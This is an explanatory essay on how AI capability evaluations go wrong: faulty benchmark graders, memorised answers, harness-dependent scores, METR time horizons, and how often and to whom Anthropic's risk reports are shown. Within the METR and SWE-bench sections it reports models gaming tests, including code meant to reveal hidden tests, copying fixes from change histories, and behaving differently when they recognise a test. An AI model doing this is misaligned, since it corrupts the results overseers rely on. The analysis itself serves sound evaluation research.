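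More usefully, the AUC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 during the first three steps. Hathidara traced this gain by comparing different tasks and then repeated attempts at the same task. The agent had become better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, but not clearly better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, it improved at telling attempts apart, but only in the early steps.

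A user could rely on such an agent to refuse tasks that are too hard for it, but less so to notice when its attempt at a manageable task is going wrong. These results come from small models, and Hathidara's test with a model twice the size was too limited to show whether the method works better with larger models.

### Learning the wrong lesson from bad luck

Some agents keep notes on past tasks and read them before new ones, which lets them use feedback from earlier conversations without any training. The danger is that an agent may base a rule on a result that was due to chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in October 2026 with 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The experiment was about the reliability of an agent's tools, not the agent's own, but an agent that learns about its own abilities from a few results faces the same problem.

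Nakayashiki created 256 imaginary jobs, each with two tools and a log of how often each tool had worked. In one sample job, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. A model read a scripted account of one more run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%. Yet after such a failure, models that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that saw the same log and failure but read an irrelevant note instead chose it 0.4% of the time.

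The models showed no clear sign of the opposite mistake, which would be to take a lucky success as evidence that a tool was good. When the worse tool had happened to work, they chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. They did sometimes mistake bad luck for a bad decision, while the store managers who remembered their rankings too favourably erred in the other direction.

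Some of the switches may have been defensible. Half of the logs stated that failures were independent, one-off events. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had stopped working. The lesson's effect was only about 4 percentage points when the log included the statement, compared with 18 when it didn't.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed, with or without the lesson, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time with the lesson. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

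The instructions for writing lessons may have caused part of the problem. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, an existing method that uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure. The instruction after a failure is to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something was wrong with the decision. Adding a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both outcomes, which allowed the model to recommend no change, reduced them to 3.1%.

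Nobody has replicated the study, and real agents face messier choices than picking between two tools with long, accurate logs. Nakayashiki tested the remedies only on failures caused by bad luck, so an agent with the revised instructions might be slower to notice when a tool has broken.

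## What do people learn when the evaluation itself is wrong?

Feedback can correct a judgement only if the record of successes and failures is right. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks, but an automatic grader rejects a fifth of its correct solutions. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from 4.8 percentage points to 0.48, but the expected score is still 16 points too low.

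Statisticians call the luck in such a score noise and the persistent error bias. The typical total error is √(bias² + standard error²), which comes to 16.7 points with 100 tasks and 16.0 with 10,000. A hundred times as much testing barely improves the score, but it narrows the 95% interval from about 55–73% to about 63–65%, so readers become much surer of a wrong figure. (Recruiting more developers for METR's second productivity trial would likewise not have brought back the tasks they withheld.)

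Performance feedback would then make users' judgements less accurate. A user who correctly says 80% would see a record that makes her look 16 points overconfident, and she would learn to say 64%.

Graders can also accept wrong solutions. If a grader rejects a share r of correct solutions and accepts a share a of wrong ones, a model with a true success rate of s should score:

expected score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

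If a grader marks a fifth of correct solutions wrong and a fifth of wrong solutions correct, a model that solves 80% of tasks scores 68%, while one that solves 20% scores 32%. The grader therefore underrates strong models and overrates weak ones.

### Tests that reject good work

OpenAI tried to prevent this problem when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 software repair problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the record score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the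 problems.

The most common fault was a test that required details the problem description didn't mention. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for fixes beyond the problem described. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

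The 59.4% is a share of the problems that o3 often failed, so it covers about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the record of 80.9% would be close to the maximum. The AI Digest forecasters, whose median forecast was 88%, may have been too high mainly because they overestimated the quality of the tests.

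OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher then looked more closely and judged 200 of them broken, while engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

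This matters for the evidence on AI systems' self-knowledge, because Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of those were impossible to pass, GPT-5.2-Codex's 35% success rate would correspond to 50% on the sound tasks. Its average estimate of 73% would still be 23 points too high, instead of 38. The repair that failed over the exact name of a browser setting may have come from one of these broken tasks.

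Broken tasks don't always lower the score. The record on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken 30% of tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. On other broken tasks, the model may have guessed the missing requirement or already known it.

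### Remembering the answers

SWE-bench problems come from public software projects, which many AI companies also use as training data. To look for signs that models had trained on the problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three models could reproduce details of some original repairs or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier.

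GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, so memory contributed at most 6.2 points from these problems.

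Strict tests lower scores and exposure to the problems in training raises them, so it's impossible to tell from one score how large either effect is. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure. It found that models did better on problems they had seen, but it doesn't say how many points this adds, so the conclusion is plausible but imprecise.

A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after discovering that some models were copying fixes from the projects' change histories.

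### One model, two scores

A score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. Its score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two harnesses keep different information from one move to the next. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, built around features OpenAI designed, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

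| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness also changes what a researcher would conclude about why the model succeeds. Reasoning effort seems to matter enormously on the standard harness but makes almost no difference on the other.

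OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), written by two of its staff, explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra confirm that memory matters a great deal.

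Astra's two scores are both correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's models the same way. The other score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra in a product with the memory features.

Readers can misjudge how much a model has improved when they compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% spread widely alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Changing the harness therefore accounted for 37 points of the apparent 92-point improvement. The remaining 55 points are still a very large improvement.

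### Tasks that are too short

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks that take people different amounts of time and fits a curve to its success rates. This works only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with an estimate of about 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

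As a simplified example, suppose the odds of success equal the model's horizon divided by the length of the task. On a 16-hour task, a model with a 32-hour horizon succeeds 67% of the time, and one with a 64-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time. Over ten such tasks, they would average 6.7 and 8 successes, and luck typically moves either result by more than one. On one-hour tasks, their success rates would be about 97% and 98.5%. Thousands of short tasks could distinguish those rates in principle, but a grader that wrongly rejected 2% of the 64-hour model's solutions would hide the difference.

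In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, and the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In some submissions, for instance, the model included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) reports three results.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
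|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

Each rule for scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a weakness. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

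METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure, or only the 270-hour one, would have learned something that METR didn't believe. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a correctly graded result may be a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

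METR has since made its tests longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that one new task was to design an AI evaluation. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks can measure more advanced capabilities, but tasks like this one have to be judged by people, who may disagree, instead of by an automatic test. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

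### A correct score and a wrong conclusion

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a test even when it is graded perfectly. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract abilities such as intelligence. It applies this distinction to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get about 65% of them right. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer questions of this kind, weaker evidence that it can answer open-ended questions or questions in other sciences, and very little evidence of a general ability to reason.

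Two studies of biology novices show how much the choice of test can matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). These problems did not test work in a real laboratory, where people might expect a large benefit too.

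In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on practical tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. A random half could use the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

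The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show that AI was useless. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes both a large harm and a large benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and pooling all five gives an estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

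A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a fourfold benefit seems unlikely. But this applies only to models from mid-2025. The two studies also measured different things, since one scored answers and the other required living cells and working samples.

Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often did better than novices using them. A benchmark that tests only the model would therefore overstate what a novice can do with its help. Novices may do worse partly because they can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next.

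Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group (about 21 people) and 12% of the internet group (about 9) to succeed. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did. Luck could explain the shortfall in the internet group, but not the one in the AI group. The researchers had assumed even higher rates when they planned the trial, 40.4% for the AI group and 18.8% for the internet group.

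Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. We can't tell whether the AI users ended up closer to the truth, because the real benefit is still so uncertain after the trial.

### When a flawed benchmark is still useful

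Defenders of imperfect benchmarks argue that a test can rank models correctly even if every score is wrong. The formula for grading errors supports this, because a better model has a higher expected score as long as r and a are the same for every model and add up to less than 1. For example, under the grader that rejects a fifth of correct solutions, models that solve 80% and 60% of tasks would score 64% and 48%, which is still the right order.

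The argument fails when the errors favour one model over another. Test answers in the training data help only the models trained on them, and a harness can suit one company's models better than another's. The argument also fails near the top of the scale, where the models have solved nearly all the sound tasks and differ mainly on the faulty ones.

A trend can also be right when the individual measurements are wrong. If METR's tasks made every model's time horizon look twice as long as it really is, the doubling time would still be right, because each model would appear one doubling further along. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR (2026) found that the overall doubling time still stayed within the earlier confidence interval.

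This is only partly reassuring, because the two sets shared many tasks. The estimates also fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes progress look faster. For models since 2024, the doubling time dropped from 109 days to 89.

The trend on a benchmark may also differ from the trend in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks inside those companies than the benchmark trend implies. He says that the length of real work tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it.

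In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the benchmark's tasks involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. He concludes that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. That seems too strong. Even if a high horizon proves little, a low one is informative, because a model that can't finish a tidy eight-hour programming task is unlikely to finish an untidy one.

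Combining many benchmarks helps with some of these problems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes a METR report from November 2026 that uses such an index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If one benchmark is too harsh and another too lenient, their errors partly cancel. The index still keeps any bias that all the benchmarks share, such as favouring tidy tasks with automatic grading.

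The defence is most convincing when someone has checked that gains on the benchmark carry over to other tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, where training methods that scored higher also tended to produce better models for other tasks.

### Corrections, private tasks and reruns

Testers can often correct a grading error by measuring it. In the opening example, running 9,900 extra tasks couldn't correct the error, but checking a sample of the rejected solutions can. The grader rejects about 3,600 of the 10,000 solutions, and 1,600 of those are correct. If engineers carefully check a random 200 of the rejected solutions, they should find about 89 correct ones. This gives a corrected success rate of about 80%, with a standard error of roughly 1.3 points.

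Auditors should check a sample of the accepted solutions as well as the rejected ones. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, five of them with wrong solutions, and fails 30, ten of them with correct solutions. Its true score is 75. Correcting only the failures would raise its score to 80, so a score that was five points too low would become five points too high. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than too lenient.

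Private tasks keep the answers out of training data, and OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. OpenAI was able to audit 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they were public.

Independent reruns show whether a score depends on who ran the test. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 before comparing models on that benchmark, and fixed several faults in the testing software in the process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 problems that Epoch AI has validated on its own systems, and labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

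But a rerun with the same tasks and grader repeats their errors. In the opening example, ten laboratories could all test the model honestly and report about 64%, and their agreement would make the wrong figure more convincing.

If the test doesn't measure the ability in question, the only remedies are to make a narrower claim or run a different test, which can be slow. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and they published the results the following February, after the companies had released newer models.

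## How often should a changing capability be measured, and who should see the result?

A publication delay like the one for Hong and colleagues' trial matters little when a capability is stable. An adult chess player's rating from last spring is still a fair guide to how she plays today. But the best AI systems have been improving so fast that a result that was accurate when measured can later be badly wrong.

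### What a delay costs

If a time horizon doubles every d months, a result that is m months old is too low by a factor of:

2^(m/d)

Suppose the time horizon of the best systems doubles every four months, a round number somewhat longer than the 89 days that METR estimated for models since 2024. If evaluators test these systems every six months and need another two months to publish, the latest result is eight months old just before the next one comes out, and the true horizon is four times as long as the published one. With monthly tests and the same publication delay, the latest result is never more than three months old, and the true horizon is at most about 1.7 times as long as the published one.

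| Time between tests | Factor if published at once | Factor if published two months later |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Three months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Six months | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Testing every three months and publishing at once keeps readers as up to date as testing every month and publishing two months later, and it takes a third as many tests.

An error of this size can change what someone does. Suppose the odds that a system completes a task equal its time horizon divided by the length of the task. A reader who believes the horizon is four hours will give the system a 33% chance of completing an eight-hour task and will probably do the task herself. If the horizon is actually 16 hours, the chance is 67%.

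A reader who knows the trend can update an old result by extrapolating, but the estimate of the trend may be wrong too. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes how METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models. Someone who extrapolated an eight-month-old result at the old rate would have multiplied it by 2.2. The new rate gives a multiplier of 4.9, so the updated figure would still have been too low by a factor of 2.2. The post says the faster trend could be an artifact, and it also plots a scenario in which growth returns to the slower rate by the end of 2026.

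This applies to the best system available at a given time. A single model changes much less after its release, although better tools and prompts can get more out of it. So someone who still uses last year's model can rely on last year's test of it.

### A judge who reacts only partly

People don't always adjust their beliefs as much as a new result warrants. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants' stated beliefs moved about half as far, on average, as the updating formula required. A judge who reacts too weakly to each result will still reach an accurate estimate eventually if the capability is fixed, but she will never catch up if it keeps growing.

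Let g be the number of doublings between one evaluation and the next, and suppose the judge closes a fraction k of the gap each time she sees a result. If she is D doublings behind just before a result, she is (1 − k)D behind just after it. By the next evaluation, she is behind by:

(1 − k)D + g

The gap stops growing when this equals D, which happens at:

D = g/k

With a four-month doubling time and a test every three months, g is 0.75. A judge who starts exactly right and closes half of the gap after each test (k = 0.5) will be 0.75 doublings behind at the first test, then 1.13, 1.31 and 1.41 at the next three. The gap approaches 1.5 doublings, a factor of about 2.8. Once it levels off, she is still behind by a factor of about 1.7 immediately after each result, and further accurate results at the same interval don't reduce this.

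A delay in publishing adds to this gap. If tests take place every six months and the results are published two months later, the same judge ends up 3.5 doublings behind, a factor of about 11. Someone who accepted each result in full would be behind by a factor of four, as shown in the table.

Because the judge knows that the capability is growing, she can raise her estimate between tests, which is much better than leaving it fixed even if she judges the trend badly. The gap between her estimate and the actual capability then depends only on how far she misjudges the growth. If she assumes a doubling time of seven months when it is really four, her estimate settles 0.64 doublings behind the actual capability, a factor of about 1.6.

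### Reacting to noise

The obvious advice is to set k to 1 and accept every result in full. The trouble is that results contain luck. If the variance of a single result is σ², the luck in past results leaves the judge's belief with a variance of:

σ²k / (2 − k)

This equals σ² at k = 1 but only a third of σ² at k = 0.5, because at k = 0.5 the judge is in effect averaging over several tests.

Measurement noise can be as large as the growth in capability. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about one doubling. The table below uses that figure for a quarterly test and assumes that a monthly test has only a third as many tasks, which triples the variance. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared gap and the variance.

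| Tests | Share of gap closed each time | Gap, in doublings | Noise, in doublings | Typical error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 50% | 1.50 | 0.58 | 1.61 |
| Quarterly | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Monthly, a third of the tasks | 100% | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| Monthly, a third of the tasks | 40% | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.07 |

With the same total number of tasks, monthly testing gives the best outcome here when the judge averages results over several months and the worst when the judge relies only on the latest result.

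Several assumptions of this illustrative model fail in practice. It assumes that the luck in each test is independent, but evaluators often reuse the same tasks, so an error in the tasks recurs and averaging can't remove it. Growth also comes in steps, when companies release new AI models. If a new release doubles the record on the day after a half-yearly test, readers won't find out for nearly six months, although the average growth rate is unchanged. And if progress stalls, a judge who adds the usual growth between tests will overestimate capability.

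The test can change as well. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, and some were too far behind the best systems to affect the trend. The oldest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Anyone who compares an old figure for one model with a new figure for another may mistake a change in the test for a change in capability.

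### When more frequent feedback made decisions worse

Experiments show that people can overreact to the latest result. *Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four experiments on managing stock. When demand contained random noise, people who got feedback more often made worse decisions.

In the first experiment in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, 76 students each ran an imaginary shop selling a perishable product, over two 30-day games. Some ordered stock every day, and others about twice a week or once a week. At the end of each ordering period they saw their profits and the demand for each day in it, so they all got the same daily demand figures, but in batches of different sizes. The students who ordered daily earned less than the others, particularly when demand varied a lot, because they tended to give too much weight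 to the previous day.

The daily group also made more decisions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing results more often from the effect of acting on them more often. A more important limitation for AI evaluation is that demand fluctuated at random within a fixed range, with no growth (g = 0 in the model). The students had no trend to keep up with, so nothing offset the harm of reacting to noise. The experiment shows that this harm exists, but not whether it would outweigh the harm of being out of date about something that doubles every four months.

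Lurie and Swaminathan advise managers who get frequent feedback to temper their reactions to the most recent figures, according to Georgia Tech's *Real-time Business Data Can Hurt Decision-making*, which describes an early version of the research. They don't conclude that managers should collect less data.

Very frequent feedback can even help. In stock-ordering problems like this one, people tend to order an amount too close to average demand, even when the profit margin makes a larger or smaller order better. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* reports that enough experience greatly reduced or even eliminated this error. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* explains that participants chose a stock level, saw how it performed every few seconds, and could change it at any time. They saw hundreds of outcomes,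 compared with a few dozen in the usual experiment. The improvement carried over to slower versions of the task.

The two findings are compatible. A student who placed a new order every day judged each order by one day's sales, while someone who leaves a stock level alone for a minute sees about a dozen results of the same decision, enough to average out some of the luck. The newer study attributes the improvement to repeated feedback on a given decision rather than to the chance to try many strategies.

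A field experiment on customer satisfaction suggests the same. Strategic Finance's *When Less (Frequent) Is More* describes how researchers gave professionals feedback either weekly or monthly, and either as a summary (their average score for the period) or in detail (their score for each job). Detailed monthly feedback could produce better performance than detailed weekly feedback. The research paper on the experiment, *The Performance Effect of Feedback Frequency and Detail*, notes that a perfectly rational professional would do best with detailed weekly feedback, since she would use all of it efficiently.

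These results suggest testing often but presenting each new result beside the earlier ones. Unlike a headline about a new record, METR's chart does this, since it plots every model METR has measured by release date.

### Feedback that takes up too much attention

Frequent feedback can also lower performance, even if every result is exact. In *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance*, Lam, DeRue and colleagues (2011) found that more frequent feedback improved performance only up to a point. According to SmartBrief's *How much feedback is too much?*, participants spent 70 minutes on a defence simulation and received feedback two, four, seven or 14 times. Performance peaked at seven times, or once every ten minutes, and was significantly lower at 14.

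Lam and colleagues argue that because people have limited attention, very frequent feedback reduces the effort they put into the task. Their measurements of effort supported this. According to SmartBrief, too much feedback did the most harm while people were still learning the simulation.

The experiment measured how well people did the task, not whether they became better judges of their own ability. The ten-minute figure is also specific to that simulation, so it isn't a basis for a testing schedule. But the mechanism could apply to evaluators too, because a team that is always preparing the next report has less time to improve its tests.

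### From three months to six

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI systems. That version required the company to repeat its evaluations every three months. In a review a year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late. It said the delay had produced better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

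The same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a model can look less capable than it is. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over comprehensive testing and better methods.

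Whether the longer interval was worthwhile depends on how fast capability grows. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, an extra three months of age makes a result too low by a factor of about 1.35, so waiting is worthwhile if the extra time removes a larger error than that. At a doubling time of four months the factor is 1.7, so a test has to improve much more to justify the same wait. Anthropic made its decision in 2024 partly because of one late round, and the argument for six months has weakened as progress has sped up.

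### Testing by date or by progress

An evaluator can also schedule tests according to progress instead of the calendar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it.

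A trigger of this kind prompts more frequent tests when progress speeds up. Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress is effective compute going from ninefold growth a year to 81-fold. At the slower rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would prompt a test first. At the faster rate, it takes less than four months. With a fixed six-month interval, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one.

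The more effective compute can grow between tests, the larger the safety margin has to be. The original policy called for tests that would leave a sixfold buffer of effective compute below a dangerous level of capability. That buffer is large enough if a test comes after every fourfold increase, but if tests come every six months and effective compute grows ninefold in that time, a model can reach the dangerous level before its next test.

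Anthropic couldn't establish the buffer. Its tests in one domain weren't designed to measure it, and the company said its techniques couldn't support confident predictions of this kind. It removed the requirement and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

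Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's models and the dangers they pose. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A report's information can therefore be about seven months old by the time the next one appears, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to grow by a factor of 3.4.

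Two other rules shorten the wait for particular models. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, though the rule sets no deadline for making that determination. The company also publishes a system card, a document on capabilities and safety, with new models. The seven-month delay therefore matters most for the overall picture and for models that outsiders can't use.

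In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite welcomes the removal of some old requirements that they think distorted Anthropic's safety work. The experience with the three-month interval makes this believable, but Anthropic also benefits from looser rules.

METR has no fixed schedule and tests models only as its capacity allows. It publishes its results, along with the raw data and the code for its analysis. Many evaluators use Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and shared software like this makes it easier for others to repeat a test.

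| | Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | METR's time-horizon page |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an evaluation or report | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | The calendar, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | A public release that METR has the capacity to test |
| Longest interval | Six months, plus about a month for testing | Six months | None set |
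| Who does the work | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | METR |
| Who sees the result | Executives and overseers in full; the public in part | Executives, overseers and at least 200 employees in full; the public in part | Everyone |
| Prediction recorded first? | Informal forecasts of the next results | Not required | The published trend implies one |

### Who sees the result, and when

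A test can only correct the beliefs of people who learn the result. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff with ordinary clearance see a version with minimal redactions, and the public sees a version with the redactions marked.

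Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full version. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. The change has a drawback, because employees who use the models every day are well placed to notice when a report doesn't match what they see. The policy also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important.

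Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that readers of the public version couldn't properly assess its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The comments may therefore arrive five weeks after the board gets the report, and even longer after the chief executive approved it. That may be too late for the current decision, though the comments can still inform the next one. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews before the board considers a report, and that it may eventually require this.

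Outsiders can evaluate a model before its release, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Testing at that stage lets the people who decide on the release see the results without delay, although the public may still have to wait. METR also reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR's risk assessments draw on its own tests, extrapolation and information it requests from the companies, so they depend partly on what the companies are willing to share.

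### When a threshold depends on judgement

The choice of judge matters more when a result is close to a threshold. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval that includes rates above and below double. METR's index may not match Anthropic's definition of progress, but the estimate shows that even a careful measurement can leave it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed.

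Anthropic had already found an earlier form of this threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do the work of an entry-level researcher. It also said that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

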